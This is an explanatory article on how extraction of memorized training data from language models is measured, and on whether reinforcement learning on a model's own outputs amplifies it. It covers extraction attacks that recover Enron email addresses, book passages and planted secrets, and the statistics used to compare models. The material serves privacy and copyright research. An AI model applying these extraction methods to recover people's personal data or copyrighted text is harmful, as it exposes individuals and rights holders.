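# Reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs and the exposure of its training data

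## What are training data exposure and reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs?

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one small piece at a time. Its developers train it on an enormous collection of existing writing, and it memorizes some passages well enough to reproduce them word for word. Training data exposure is the degree to which these passages appear in the model's outputs, or would appear if someone tried to extract them.

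Reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs is a form of further training, or fine-tuning. The model writes some texts, a scoring procedure rates them, and training then adjusts the model to make the better-rated texts more likely. Developers mostly use it to make models more helpful or better at mathematics. *Amplifying Training Data Exposure through Fine-Tuning with Pseudo-Labeled Memberships* (Oh, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) instead used it to reward models for writing text that looked like their original training data, then compared the results with the reference model, which is the model before fine-tuning.

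### How memorized text can stay out of sight

A language model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product:

p(passage | prompt) = p(token 1 | prompt) × p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

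Products like this shrink fast. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, work out a case in which every token of a continuation has a 90% probability. At 50 tokens, the model produces the complete continuation about 0.5% of the time. At 100 tokens the figure is about 0.0027%. So a model can be nearly certain of a passage at every single step and still almost never write the whole of it. (For text it has not memorized, the probability of an exact 50-token match is normally far smaller again.)

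Whether a model reproduces training text also depends on the rule for picking tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Random sampling draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, with a "temperature" setting that flattens or sharpens the distribution, and top-k sampling first discards all but the k most probable candidates. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) prompted Pythia 12B, an open model, with the first 50 tokens of a training text. For the next 36 tokens, the model's top choice matched the text. At the 37th, the right token ranked second, so greedy decoding diverged from the text, and a test that used it alone would have missed the memorization. Under top-k sampling, the model had a 16.2% chance, or about one in six, of producing the full 50-token continuation.

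Memorization is different from exposure. A model has memorized a specific piece of training text if its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) store the text and somebody can get the model to reproduce it. Exposure also depends on the prompt, the sampling rule and the number of attempts. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction between memorization, which is a fact about the model, and extraction, which is a fact about its outputs. Extraction means obtaining training text by sampling from the model, and some memorized text is never obtained this way.

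Models vary widely in how much text they memorize and how easily it can be extracted. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues found that most of the models they tested had not memorized most of their 200 sample books, in whole or in part. But they extracted a near-perfect copy of the first *Harry Potter* book from Llama 3.1 70B by prompting it with the opening few words. Other memorized text appears only after thousands of attempts, or after a prompt that no ordinary user would type. Chat training also hides some memorized text, because it teaches a model to converse and to decline certain requests instead of continuing a document. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that this training does not eliminate memorization.

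Text that a model fails to produce is not necessarily stored intact inside it. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) call a piece of private information "hidden" when direct questions seldom recover it, and they say that this proves neither deletion nor intact storage.

In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) define memorization by whether suitable prompts can induce near-copies of training examples, and they decline to say that a model "contains" its training data. The choice of wording makes little difference to an experimenter, because the evidence is usually the model's output either way, but it may matter to a court.

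### Four kinds of training data

Developers train a model in stages, and the text from each stage could be exposed separately. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the proportions of text from each stage for OLMo 2, an open model with published training data.

Pre-training text, such as web pages, books and code, is by far the largest part of the training data. The model first learns to predict tokens from this text. OLMo 2 used 22.4 terabytes of it, plus 5.14 terabytes of higher-quality material near the end of pre-training. Supervised fine-tuning examples pair prompts with good answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce those answers. OLMo 2 had 939,000 of these examples. Preference data records which of two answers is better. Developers can use it to train a separate scoring network, called a reward model, or train the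 language model directly on the comparisons, as OLMo 2's developers did with 378,000 samples. The final part is the prompts for reinforcement learning, and OLMo 2 had 29,900 of them.

Pappu and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback uses only the prompts in a dataset, even when each prompt is paired with a written answer. The model trains on answers it writes itself. In tasks with a checkable solution, the correct answer affects training only through the score.

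Barbero and colleagues found that open models readily reproduce data from two later stages of training, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Whether reinforcement learning makes a model repeat more of its pre-training text is a separate question, which their finding does not settle. In their survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found only limited research on how memorization carries through reinforcement learning.

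Pre-training text is the main and most interesting case. It is the largest and least curated body of data. It is also normally absent from the reinforcement learning stage, so if its exposure rises during that stage, the only new copies the model could have trained on are those it generated in its own samples.

### One round of reinforcement learning

Suppose the prompt is an obscure factual question. The model writes several answers by random sampling, so they differ. Training is on-policy when the answers come from the current version of the model, not from an earlier version or another source.

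Each answer then gets a score, called the reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score usually comes from a reward model that imitates human preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from an automatic check, such as whether the answer includes the correct date.

The training program then compares each reward with a baseline, roughly the score one would expect for that prompt. The difference is the advantage. The update to the weights raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of answers with a negative one. In symbols, it follows the average, over the model's own samples, of

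advantage(answer) × ∇ log p(answer | prompt)

where ∇ log p is the direction in which to move the weights so that the answer becomes more likely. The adjusted model writes the next batch of answers, and the cycle repeats.

The scoring does all the work here. It is tempting to think that a model which trains on its own text must become more and more like itself, as if by echo. On average it doesn't. Li and colleagues show that if a model trains on exact, unfiltered samples from itself, the expected gradient is zero. A sketch of the reason fits on one line:

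Σ p(answer) × ∇ log p(answer) = Σ ∇ p(answer) = ∇ 1 = 0

Training a model on an answer it sampled raises that answer's probability. The model samples each answer in proportion to its probability, and all the probabilities must add to 1, so without selection these changes cancel on average. A single batch will still shift the weights by chance, but a consistent shift requires a reward, a filter, or a sampling rule that favors some texts over others. The question is then whether that shift favors memorized text.

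Most recipes add a brake, the KL penalty. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it is the average, over texts the current model writes, of the logarithm of their current probability divided by their probability under the starting model. The training objective becomes

average reward − β × KL(current model ‖ starting model)

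*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on these methods, explains that a larger β keeps the model closer to where it began and leaves less room to increase reward. The constraint is there because rewards are imperfect measures of what developers want, and hard optimization will lead the model to exploit their flaws.

The KL penalty limits exposure less than it may seem to, because it averages over everything the model writes. If the probability of one rare passage rises tenfold, from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand, and all other texts keep their relative proportions, the divergence grows by only about 0.000014. Some runs don't use the penalty. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, set its coefficient, β, to zero.

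### Four training methods

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) was the standard algorithm in early RLHF, including OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022. In each round, the model samples new answers, a learned reward model scores them, and PPO trains the model on them. Another learned component, the value function, predicts the expected score, which serves as the baseline. PPO also "clips" its updates, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability too much at once.

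*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which saves a good deal of memory by dropping the value function, typically a network as large as the model itself. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus this baseline, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer out of four is right and scores 1 while the others score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all four score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. GRPO also trains on the model's own samples throughout, and it works with either a reward model or an automatic check.

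Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is simpler. The model writes many answers to each prompt (Lambert mentions 10 to 30 or more), a reward model ranks them, and the model is trained on the best ones with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Poor answers are discarded, so training does not directly make them less likely. The answers usually come from the model as it was at the start of the round, so they match the current model slightly less well as training goes on. Some developers also mix in answers from other models.

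Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a model without a reward model or a sampling loop. It takes pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and widens the gap between their probabilities, measured relative to the starting model. Both probabilities often fall, but the rejected answer's falls further. Lambert classes DPO as off-policy by default because the pairs exist before training begins and can come from anywhere. For the open model Olmo 3, the preferred answers came from one outside model and the rejected answers from a smaller one. The recipe for Tülu 3, another open model, included answers from the model being trained. DPO therefore counts as training on a model's own outputs only in experiments whose pairs include that model's answers.

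There is some reason to suspect that these methods affect memorized text. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (RRV, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) describes an argument from recent work that RLVR mainly amplifies behaviors the base model already has and adds little that is new. If that is right, RLVR could also amplify the recitation of memorized passages, but it won't necessarily do so, and most rewards have nothing to do with recitation.

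### Why it matters

Pre-training text includes real people's names, email addresses and phone numbers. Zhang and Mireshghallah argue that a model may still contain these details even if they don't appear in its ordinary outputs. If later training can change what a model outputs, a privacy test of the original model may not hold for versions fine-tuned from it. On copyright, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues argue that a model that has memorized a substantial part of a book may itself count as an infringing copy, and that copies in its outputs are a separate legal matter and less likely to be fair use. Bad measurements can also do harm. Cooper reports that actual and prospective plaintiffs have been asking about a fine-tuning study whose headline figures Cooper considers invalid.

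Does reinforcement or preference-style training on a model's own outputs increase the exposure of its pre-training data? And how could we tell, given that a model can produce a familiar-looking sentence by luck, by good guessing, or because the prompt revealed it?

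## How is the exposure of training data measured?

Experimenters can test whether fine-tuning has changed exposure by measuring it in the model before and after, but the answer can depend on the measure. Hayes and colleagues compared Pythia 1B and GPT-Neo 1.3B, two open models of similar size with the same training dataset. Pythia reproduced more of a sample of 10,000 emails under greedy decoding, but GPT-Neo reproduced more under repeated random sampling, at every number of attempts. Both results are valid, but the second is closer to what a user could get by trying many times.

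### Counting copies in open-ended samples

The most direct measure does not look for any particular training text. The experimenter gives the model an empty prompt, samples many texts, and counts those that share at least 50 consecutive tokens with the training corpus. Oh and colleagues sampled 100,000 texts of 256 tokens each.

The 50-token threshold is meant to rule out coincidental matches. Nasr and colleagues compared a large training dataset with news articles written after it was created and, apart from direct quotations, found no overlap longer than 25 tokens. They doubled that length to be safe. They also excluded strings such as repeated spaces and lists of numbers, which can match at any length without meaning much.

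Searching trillions of tokens for every 50-token string would take forever without an index. The usual index is a suffix array, which Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, illustrate with the word "banana". A suffix is everything from some position to the end. In alphabetical order, the suffixes of "banana" are:

a (starts at letter 6), ana (4), anana (2), banana (1), na (5), nana (3)

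The array stores only the starting positions: 6, 4, 2, 1, 5, 3. To look up "ana", a program checks the middle entry, discards the half of the array that cannot contain a match, and repeats. The two occurrences, which start at positions 4 and 2 in the text, are next to each other in the array. In a corpus of a trillion tokens, the search takes about 40 steps.

The count misses near-copies and sequences shorter than 50 tokens, such as a name with a phone number. It also misses copies of any training data that the experimenter doesn't have. For example, Oh and colleagues searched only ten of the twelve datasets used to train OPT, the model family they studied, because one was no longer available in its original form and another was too big.

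Some matches with training data hardly matter. Lee and colleagues found one 61-word sentence about wedding design 61,036 times in C4, a standard web corpus. A model that outputs this sentence reveals no private information, but it gets the same score as a model that outputs a medical record.

A model that produced one memorized passage thousands of times would have a high rate of copying but reveal almost none of its training data, so Nasr and colleagues also count distinct memorized strings. This count depends on the number of samples. After a billion tokens of output, Pythia 1.4B had produced 811,384 distinct memorized strings and GPT-Neo 6B had produced 591,475. With much more sampling, the order reversed because Pythia ran short of new strings sooner. A count from a fixed number of samples therefore shows how readily a model produces memorized text, but is a poor guide to how much it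 has memorized.

### Prompting with the start of a training text

In a targeted test, the experimenter splits a known training text in two, prompts the model with the first part (the prefix), and checks whether the model continues with the second. Each part is commonly 50 tokens long, and decoding is usually greedy. Nasr and colleagues call text that passes this test "discoverably" memorized. They reserve "extractably" memorized for text that someone without the training data could obtain. The distinction matters for privacy because an outsider seldom has the exact 50 tokens that come before a secret.

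An exact match is a harsh standard: one changed comma and the text fails. Many experimenters therefore allow near-copies, using

normalized edit distance = edits needed to turn one text into the other ÷ length of the longer text

where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one unit. Four replaced tokens in 50 give a distance of 0.08. Pappu and colleagues set their limit at 0.1.

*LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization* (Chen and Shokri, 2026) gives the model the true text up to each point and counts the positions, k out of n, at which the true next token is not the model's first choice. Suppose a model completes "Alice's ID is" with nine zeros when the real number is 123 456 789. The greedy output looks harmless, but k is only 2 if two corrections would be enough for the model to get the other digits right.

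These measures can differ widely on the same passage, as they do on the one where Pythia 12B went wrong at the 37th token. The greedy output differed from the true continuation by 16% of tokens, so it would fail both a 0.1 limit and the exact test. But k was only 1 out of 50, because the model's first choice was right everywhere else. If fine-tuning made the correct token the first choice there too, the passage would count as a new extraction under the exact test, although the model's memory of it had barely changed.

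### Calculating the chance of extraction

Hayes and colleagues avoid this cliff edge by working with probabilities. Let q be the chance that the model produces the exact continuation in one attempt. It fails n independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success reaches p when

n ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

A user needs about 2,302 attempts for a 90% chance of seeing a text with q = 0.001. If fine-tuning raises q to 0.004, the user needs only about 575. Greedy decoding might show no difference between the two models.

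Nobody has to sample thousands of texts to get these numbers. One pass through the model gives the probability of each token in the true continuation, and their product is q. Hayes and colleagues checked the shortcut by sampling 1,000 continuations for each of 250 texts, and the observed frequencies agreed with the formula. (It works because ordinary language models write from left to right. Diffusion language models fill in blanks in a varying order, so Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, average q over several runs.)

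To check whether a model could reproduce emails by luck given enough attempts, Hayes and colleagues ran the same calculation on 10,000 emails that were not in the training data. With 500,000 attempts and p = 0.9, Pythia 2.8B would reproduce 0.3% of the unseen continuations, against 4.4% for training emails. So luck explains little of the result, although the comparison is imperfect because the unseen emails came from a spam collection and the training emails from Enron, the energy company.

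The sampling rule has to be the same for every model being compared, because it limits how much text can be extracted. Under top-k sampling with k = 40, a text has zero probability if any of its tokens ranks below 40th, and no number of attempts will produce it. For Pythia 2.8B, the limit was 9.04% of the Enron sample, compared with 1.3% under greedy decoding.

There is no correct value for n or p. Hayes and colleagues point out that an attacker can often verify a phone number or credit card number by other means, so even a small chance of success may be too much for personal data. The main practical limits are that the method needs token probabilities, which a commercial service may not reveal, and that it counts only exact matches. Another version also counts near-copies, but a text has so many that adding up their probabilities takes a lot of computation.

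### Ranking a planted secret

All these tests have to deal with the possibility that a text was easy to guess. One solution is to plant a text that nobody could guess. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a model's training data. They call such an invented item a canary. After training, they ranked its probability against those of the same sentence with every other nine-digit number. The score is

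canary exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the canary)

A four-digit code has 10,000 candidates. If the model ranks the true code 5,000th, canary exposure is 1, the median for a code the model has not memorized. Exposure is 6.64 at rank 100 and reaches its maximum, 13.29, at rank 1. Each extra point means the rank has halved, so someone who guesses codes in the model's order needs half as many guesses.

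The maximum score depends on the number of candidates (it is about 30 for a nine-digit number), so scores from different candidate sets are not comparable. The score also stops rising once the canary ranks first, even if its probability keeps growing. Carlini and colleagues remove this limit by estimating the score from a curve fitted to the candidates' probabilities.

A model may not output a canary even if the canary ranks high. In the nine-digit experiment, the true number ranked first out of a billion, but it began with 2 and the most likely digit after "The random number is" was 0, so greedy decoding from that prompt would have missed it.

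Canary scores also depend on when the canaries appear in training. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, planted the same codes eight times each and found a median score of 3.26 when the copies came early and 6.80 when they came late. Adding other canaries could also raise the scores. A more basic limitation for measuring exposure of pre-training data is that someone has to plant the canaries before pre-training, so an outsider who downloads a finished model cannot add them.

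### Names, addresses and decoys

For personal details, the natural measure is recall within k attempts, the share of people whose details appear in at least one of k answers. Zhang and Mireshghallah used it with k = 10. They took 200 pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public archive of the company's emails, and prompted models for each person's address.

Email addresses are short and often predictable. Anyone who knows that a company uses the first.last format can produce thousands of correct ones. Zhang and Mireshghallah therefore removed addresses that fit any of six common patterns. They also invented 100 people with email addresses that don't appear in the corpus, and prompted the model for those addresses. The model can only produce one of these decoy addresses by guessing.

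This check is sensible, but its value depends on how closely the decoys resemble the real addresses. The decoys combined a fragment of a name with a two-digit number, which is hard to guess. A real address made of a surname and a first initial would get through the six-pattern filter and is fairly easy to guess. So zero recall on the decoys is good evidence that the model didn't produce the real addresses by random invention, but weaker evidence that it didn't make educated guesses.

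Zhang and Mireshghallah also used an open request, asking the model to list any Enron addresses it could. The count of genuine addresses should then be read alongside precision, the share of listed addresses that are genuine. If a model goes from 50 genuine addresses in a list of 100 to 100 in a list of 400, the count doubles but precision halves, and the model may only be making more guesses. Because an open request gives no name, the model can't use one to work out a particular address.

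### How much of a book comes out

Book memorization coverage, or bmc@k, is the share of a book's words that appear in the model's outputs as part of a matching run of at least k words. To calculate it in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) divide the book into excerpts, prompt the model with a plot summary of each one, and sample 100 outputs per summary. A program finds every run of k or more words that matches any part of the book, removes words that the prompt had already supplied, and discards whatever is now shorter than k words. It then marks the remaining words in the book and calculates the share marked.

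The main setting, k = 5, counts matches as short as five words. If one output contains a 40-word passage from a 1,000-word book, and eight others each contain a different five-word phrase from it, such as "he looked at her and", coverage is 8%, but half of that comes from phrases any novelist might write. Because the map combines all outputs, coverage can only go up as the experimenter samples more, and a high score doesn't mean that any single output contains much of the book.

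In Liu and colleagues' main fine-tuning experiment, average coverage was 48.54%. Of the covered words, 76.6% were in runs of five to nine words and 5.6% were in runs of more than 50. Liu and colleagues argue that the coverage does not come from short generic matches, and they cite controls with unrelated books that put the chance level well below their results, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole figure. Still, it is misleading to describe the coverage as "half the book" when most of it is in runs of under ten words. The long runs are much better evidence of memorization.

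### Detecting training data without reproducing it

Membership inference is the task of deciding whether a given text was in the training data. A method gives each text a score, often based on the probability the model assigns to it, and classifies texts above some threshold as members. Performance is usually reported as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

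AUROC measures detectability, and a text can be easy to detect but practically impossible to extract. Suppose every training text has a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰ and every comparable unseen text has a probability of 10⁻⁶³. AUROC is then a perfect 1, but the model will almost certainly never generate any of these texts. Detectability and extractability can also move in opposite directions. In one test in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (Yin, Morris and colleagues, 2026), a fine-tuned model gave a higher AUROC than the original (0.606 against 0.543), but its average overlap with the true continuations was lower on one of the paper's measures (33 against 42).

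AUROC also depends on the choice of non-members. If all the members are old books and all the non-members are new ones, a method can score well by recognizing old books. Yin and colleagues include a Wikipedia test designed to reduce date differences. On that test, a plain probability score had an AUROC of 0.457, slightly below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

### Ruling out guesses and cues

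What would show that a model reproduced a text because it had trained on it? The cleanest answer is a comparison with a model that had not. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) defines the counterfactual memorization of a text x as

average performance on x of models trained with x − average performance on x of models trained without x

If models predict an average of 90% of a text's tokens correctly when it is in their training data and 88% when it isn't, the difference is 2 percentage points, and the text was predictable without training on it. If the second figure is 20%, the difference is 70 points, and most of the accuracy comes from training on the text. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) specifies that the averages are taken over random subsets of the training data and over the randomness of training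 itself. The same models can be used to measure every text, because each subset includes some texts and omits others.

Pappu and colleagues use a version that needs less compute, with a single control model whose training data contained none of the tested texts. They count a text as memorized if the tested model produces a near-copy and the control model does not. This excludes text that is easy to guess. Their example is the code fragment "range(10", which any competent model will complete with a closing parenthesis, whether or not that line was in its training data.

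A control model is trained without the text, unlike a reference model, which has already trained on it. Comparing against a reference model shows whether fine-tuning changed the output, but a rise in measured exposure could still come from better guessing. Only a control model can directly separate guessing from memory, and for the pre-training data of a large model that would mean pre-training another one. In practice, experimenters use unseen texts, decoys and control of the prompt instead.

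The prompt needs control because it can give the answer away. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, measure this with an overlap score:

overlap = length of the longest string shared by prompt and target ÷ length of the target

Suppose the target is the phone number 555 0142 and the prompt contains the fax number 555 0143. The two numbers share six consecutive digits out of seven, so the overlap is 0.86, and a correct answer proves very little. Luo and colleagues recalculate the success rate using only cases whose overlap is below a chosen threshold.

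In tests of models with up to 13 billion parameters in 32 languages, most of the apparent leakage disappeared. The average overlap was 0.90 when the largest model correctly completed an email address from its original context and 0.50 when it failed. Excluding overlaps of 0.5 and above brought the success rate close to zero. When the prompt gave only a person's details, about 80% of the addresses recovered were Gmail addresses, mostly variations on the person's name. The models could also produce addresses that were not in their training data if the cues were strong enough.

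Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier work greatly overestimated the memorization of personal data. Their conclusion is persuasive for the models they tested, but their exact-match test used greedy decoding, which can miss memorization as described above, and their filter also discards memorized addresses that happen to resemble their owners' names. A success with low overlap is good evidence of memorization, but one with high overlap could come from either memorization or guessing, so excluding it doesn't show that the model was guessing.

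When the experimenter controls the secret, Schwarzschild and colleagues separate copying from recall by showing the secret in the prompt, hiding it, or replacing it with a different one. In one experiment, the secret was a code, and models had trained on 64 copies of each example with the code visible in the prompt. When the code was replaced, the models copied the replacement every time. When it was hidden, the median canary exposure was below 1.2, barely above the level for a code the model had not memorized.

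These checks matter just as much for comparing two models, even when both get identical prompts. Fine-tuning might make a model better at using cues or more willing to guess, and either change would look like a rise in exposure.

### The measures compared

| Measure | Access needed | What a rise means |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted count | Model outputs and a searchable copy of the training corpus | Long exact copies appear more often without a targeted prompt |
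| Prefix and continuation | Model outputs and the training texts | The model completes more training texts exactly, or nearly so |
| Probabilistic extraction | Token probabilities and the training texts | A user needs fewer attempts to obtain a text |
| Canary exposure | Control of the training data, plus token probabilities | The planted secret ranks higher among the alternatives, though it may still never appear |
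| Recall within k attempts | Model outputs and a list of true details | More people's details appear within k answers, through memory or guessing |
| Book coverage (bmc@k) | Model outputs and the book | Matching runs cover more of the book, but the runs may be short |
| Membership inference (AUROC) | Usually token probabilities, plus known members and non-members | Training texts are easier to tell from other texts, but not necessarily easier to extract |
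| Counterfactual memorization | Models trained with and without the text | Having the text in the training data makes more difference to performance on it |

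## How is amplification calculated against a reference model?

The amplification factor is the fine-tuned model's exposure divided by the reference model's exposure, with both measured the same way. If the reference model copies training text in 100 of 100,000 samples and the fine-tuned model does so in 400, the factor is 4.0. The absolute difference is 300 samples per 100,000, or 0.3 percentage points.

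The factor shows how strongly training changed the model, and the difference shows how much more text the model exposes. The two measures can rank the same results in opposite orders. A rise from one hit in a million samples to ten is a factor of 10, but few users would notice it. A rise from 40% of a list of addresses to 80% is a difference of 40 percentage points but a factor of only 2, and the factor can never exceed 2.5 from a 40% start. Medical researchers have the same problem with rare outcomes. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, a guideline for one kind of trial, recommends giving both relative and absolute effects, because relative effects alone can make a treatment look more important than it is. Reviews cited in *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* found that only 8% to 20% of trial reports give both.

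Amplification in canary exposure or AUROC is better summarized as a difference from the reference model than as a ratio, because ratios make sense only for measures with a true zero. Exposure is already a logarithm, so a rise from 5 to 10 gives a ratio of 2 even though the canary's rank has improved 32-fold. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing, so describing a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 as a 20% increase is not meaningful.

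### The interval around the factor

Another 100,000 samples from the same two models would give slightly different counts, so the factor needs an interval. The usual method works with its logarithm, because ratios are lopsided: a halving and a doubling are equally large changes, but 0.5 is closer to 1 than 2 is. Deeks and Higgins (2010), in *Statistical algorithms in Review Manager 5*, give the formulas that medical reviewers use. With a hits in n₁ samples from the fine-tuned model and c hits in n₂ samples from the reference model:

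factor = (a / n₁) ÷ (c / n₂)

standard error of ln(factor) = √(1/a + 1/c − 1/n₁ − 1/n₂)

For 400 and 100 hits, the log of the ratio is ln(4), or 1.386, and its standard error is √(0.0025 + 0.01 − 0.00002), or about 0.112. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 1.167 to 1.605. Converting back from logarithms gives an amplification factor between 3.2 and 5.0.

Now suppose a targeted test covers 200 people's addresses, and successes rise from 1 to 8. The factor is 8, twice as large as before, but the standard error is 1.06 and the interval runs from about 1 to 63. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the reference model's single success. If the reference model had recalled one more address, the factor would have been 4.

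A reference count of zero is worse because it leaves the factor undefined. Deeks and Higgins describe the common fix of adding 0.5 to every cell of the table of successes and failures. A rise from 0 to 5 in 200 then becomes a factor of 11, with an interval from 0.6 to about 200. Adding 0.1 instead would give a factor of 51. It is better to report the two counts and leave the factor out.

These intervals are approximations and are less reliable when counts are small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found in simulations that intervals based on the same kind of approximation often fail in small evaluations.

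### When independence fails

The formula assumes that the results are independent. Samples from an empty prompt are independent even if many of the hits copy the same passage, but the interval then describes only how often the model copies something, not how many different passages it can copy.

Targeted tests often break the assumption. If a model gives ten answers for each of 200 people, the 2,000 answers are not 2,000 separate pieces of evidence, because a model that knows an address will tend to get it right repeatedly. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to language models:

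design effect = 1 + ρ × (answers per person − 1)

Here ρ is the correlation between answers about the same person. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 2,000 answers carry about as much information as 364 independent ones, and the true interval is more than twice as wide as the naive one on the log scale. Overlapping excerpts from one book cause the same problem. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that the correct standard error on one reading test was about three times the naive one. The solution is to treat the person or the book as the unit, either by averaging its results first or by resampling whole groups, as *evalci* (2026) does. With only a few books, even the corrected interval will tend to be too narrow.

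However, the two models' results are likely to be correlated, because both get the same 200 names and some names are easier than others for both. This correlation can make the comparison more precise, so Miller recommends comparing the models question by question. Suppose the reference model's one success is also among the eight successes after fine-tuning. Then seven names changed from failure to success, and none changed the other way. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all seven would be gains only once in 128 times. This is decent evidence that exposure rose, although the size of the rise remains very uncertain.

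### Which reference model?

Suppose a pre-trained model recalls 30 of 200 addresses. After its developers train it to be a helpful assistant, it refuses most requests for them and recalls 5. After a further stage of reinforcement learning, it recalls 25. The final model's amplification factor is 5.0 relative to the assistant (25/5) and 0.83 relative to the pre-trained model (25/30), so recall has decreased by the second measure.

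Both calculations are correct. To isolate the effect of the reinforcement learning, the reference has to be the model immediately before that stage, which here is the assistant. Despite the factor of 5.0, the final model is less exposed than the pre-trained model, so if the pre-trained weights are public, someone who wants the addresses can get more of them from those weights. Factors for successive stages multiply (5/30 × 25/5 = 25/30), so an experimenter who tests all three models can report the change at each stage and overall.

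The starting model matters when comparing experiments. Oh and colleagues started from pre-trained models, while Zhang and Mireshghallah started from assistants that already refused some requests. Part of any rise in the assistants' exposure could be a return of exposure that earlier training had suppressed. Testing their pre-trained versions as well would help, but a prompt format that suits one kind of model may handicap the other. It is probably fairest to test each model in both formats and report all the results.

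### What can distort the factor

A change in temperature alone can produce a large factor. In the earlier example, the model gives the right token a 90% probability at each of 50 steps, so at temperature 1 it writes the full passage about 0.5% of the time. If a single rival token has the other 10%, lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares and rescales the probabilities, which raises the right token to 98.8% and the full passage to 54%. The passage then appears about 105 times as often, with no change to the weights. Other decoding settings also have an effect. For example, *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) found that using more decoding steps raised the extraction rate in diffusion language models.

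Identical settings are therefore essential, but they don't remove the problem entirely, because fine-tuning can itself sharpen a model's probabilities. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes training with random rewards as mainly changing entropy, which is how widely a model spreads its choices. If general sharpening increases exposure, the increase still affects anyone who uses the model at its normal temperature. But if the reference model exposes just as much at a lower temperature, the fine-tuning has given an attacker nothing new. Testing both models at several temperatures would show whether this is the case.

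The matching rule can create a rise in a similar way. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 1 13B reproduces a passage from *The Great Gatsby* exactly with a probability of 14.3%. Three of the close versions, including the exact one, have a total probability of 35.8%. If fine-tuning moved all of that probability onto the exact wording, the factor would be 2.5 for exact copies and 1.0 for the three versions together.

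Longer outputs have more chances to contain copied text. A 256-token sample has 207 positions at which a 50-token match could begin, and a 512-token sample has 463. Reinforcement learning can change how much a model writes, so the experimenter should fix the output length, as Oh and colleagues did, or count matches per million tokens.

Hits can repeat the same passage, so distinct passages need a separate count. For example, the reference model might produce 100 hits from 90 passages, and the fine-tuned model 400 hits, of which 250 copy one software license and the other 150 each copy a different passage. The amplification factor is then 4.0 for hits and 1.7 for distinct passages. In Oh and colleagues' results, removing duplicates cut the factor for the largest model from 4.1 to 2.6 but slightly raised it for another model.

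An incomplete copy of the training corpus makes both counts too low. If the same share of hits is missing from each, the factor is unchanged but the difference shrinks. But fine-tuning can change which sources a model copies, and then the factor can be wrong too. Suppose true hits on Wikipedia rise from 50 to 150 and hits on news articles stay at 50. The true factor is 2.0, but an experimenter without the news articles would calculate 3.0.

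Choosing the checkpoint that leaks most also inflates the amplification factor. A checkpoint is a version of the model saved partway through training. Suppose training changes nothing, and each of 200 names has a 5% chance of success whenever the experimenter tests it. The expected count is 10, but the highest count from ten independent tests will be around 15, which looks like a factor of 1.5. Zhang and Mireshghallah report the checkpoint with the highest recall for each model, so their factors are probably too high, although this effect is too small to explain a large rise. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for clinical trials, warns of a related problem when researchers repeatedly examine data as they accumulate without adjusting for it. An experimenter can avoid the bias by fixing the checkpoint in advance, or by choosing it with one set of names and measuring exposure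 on another.

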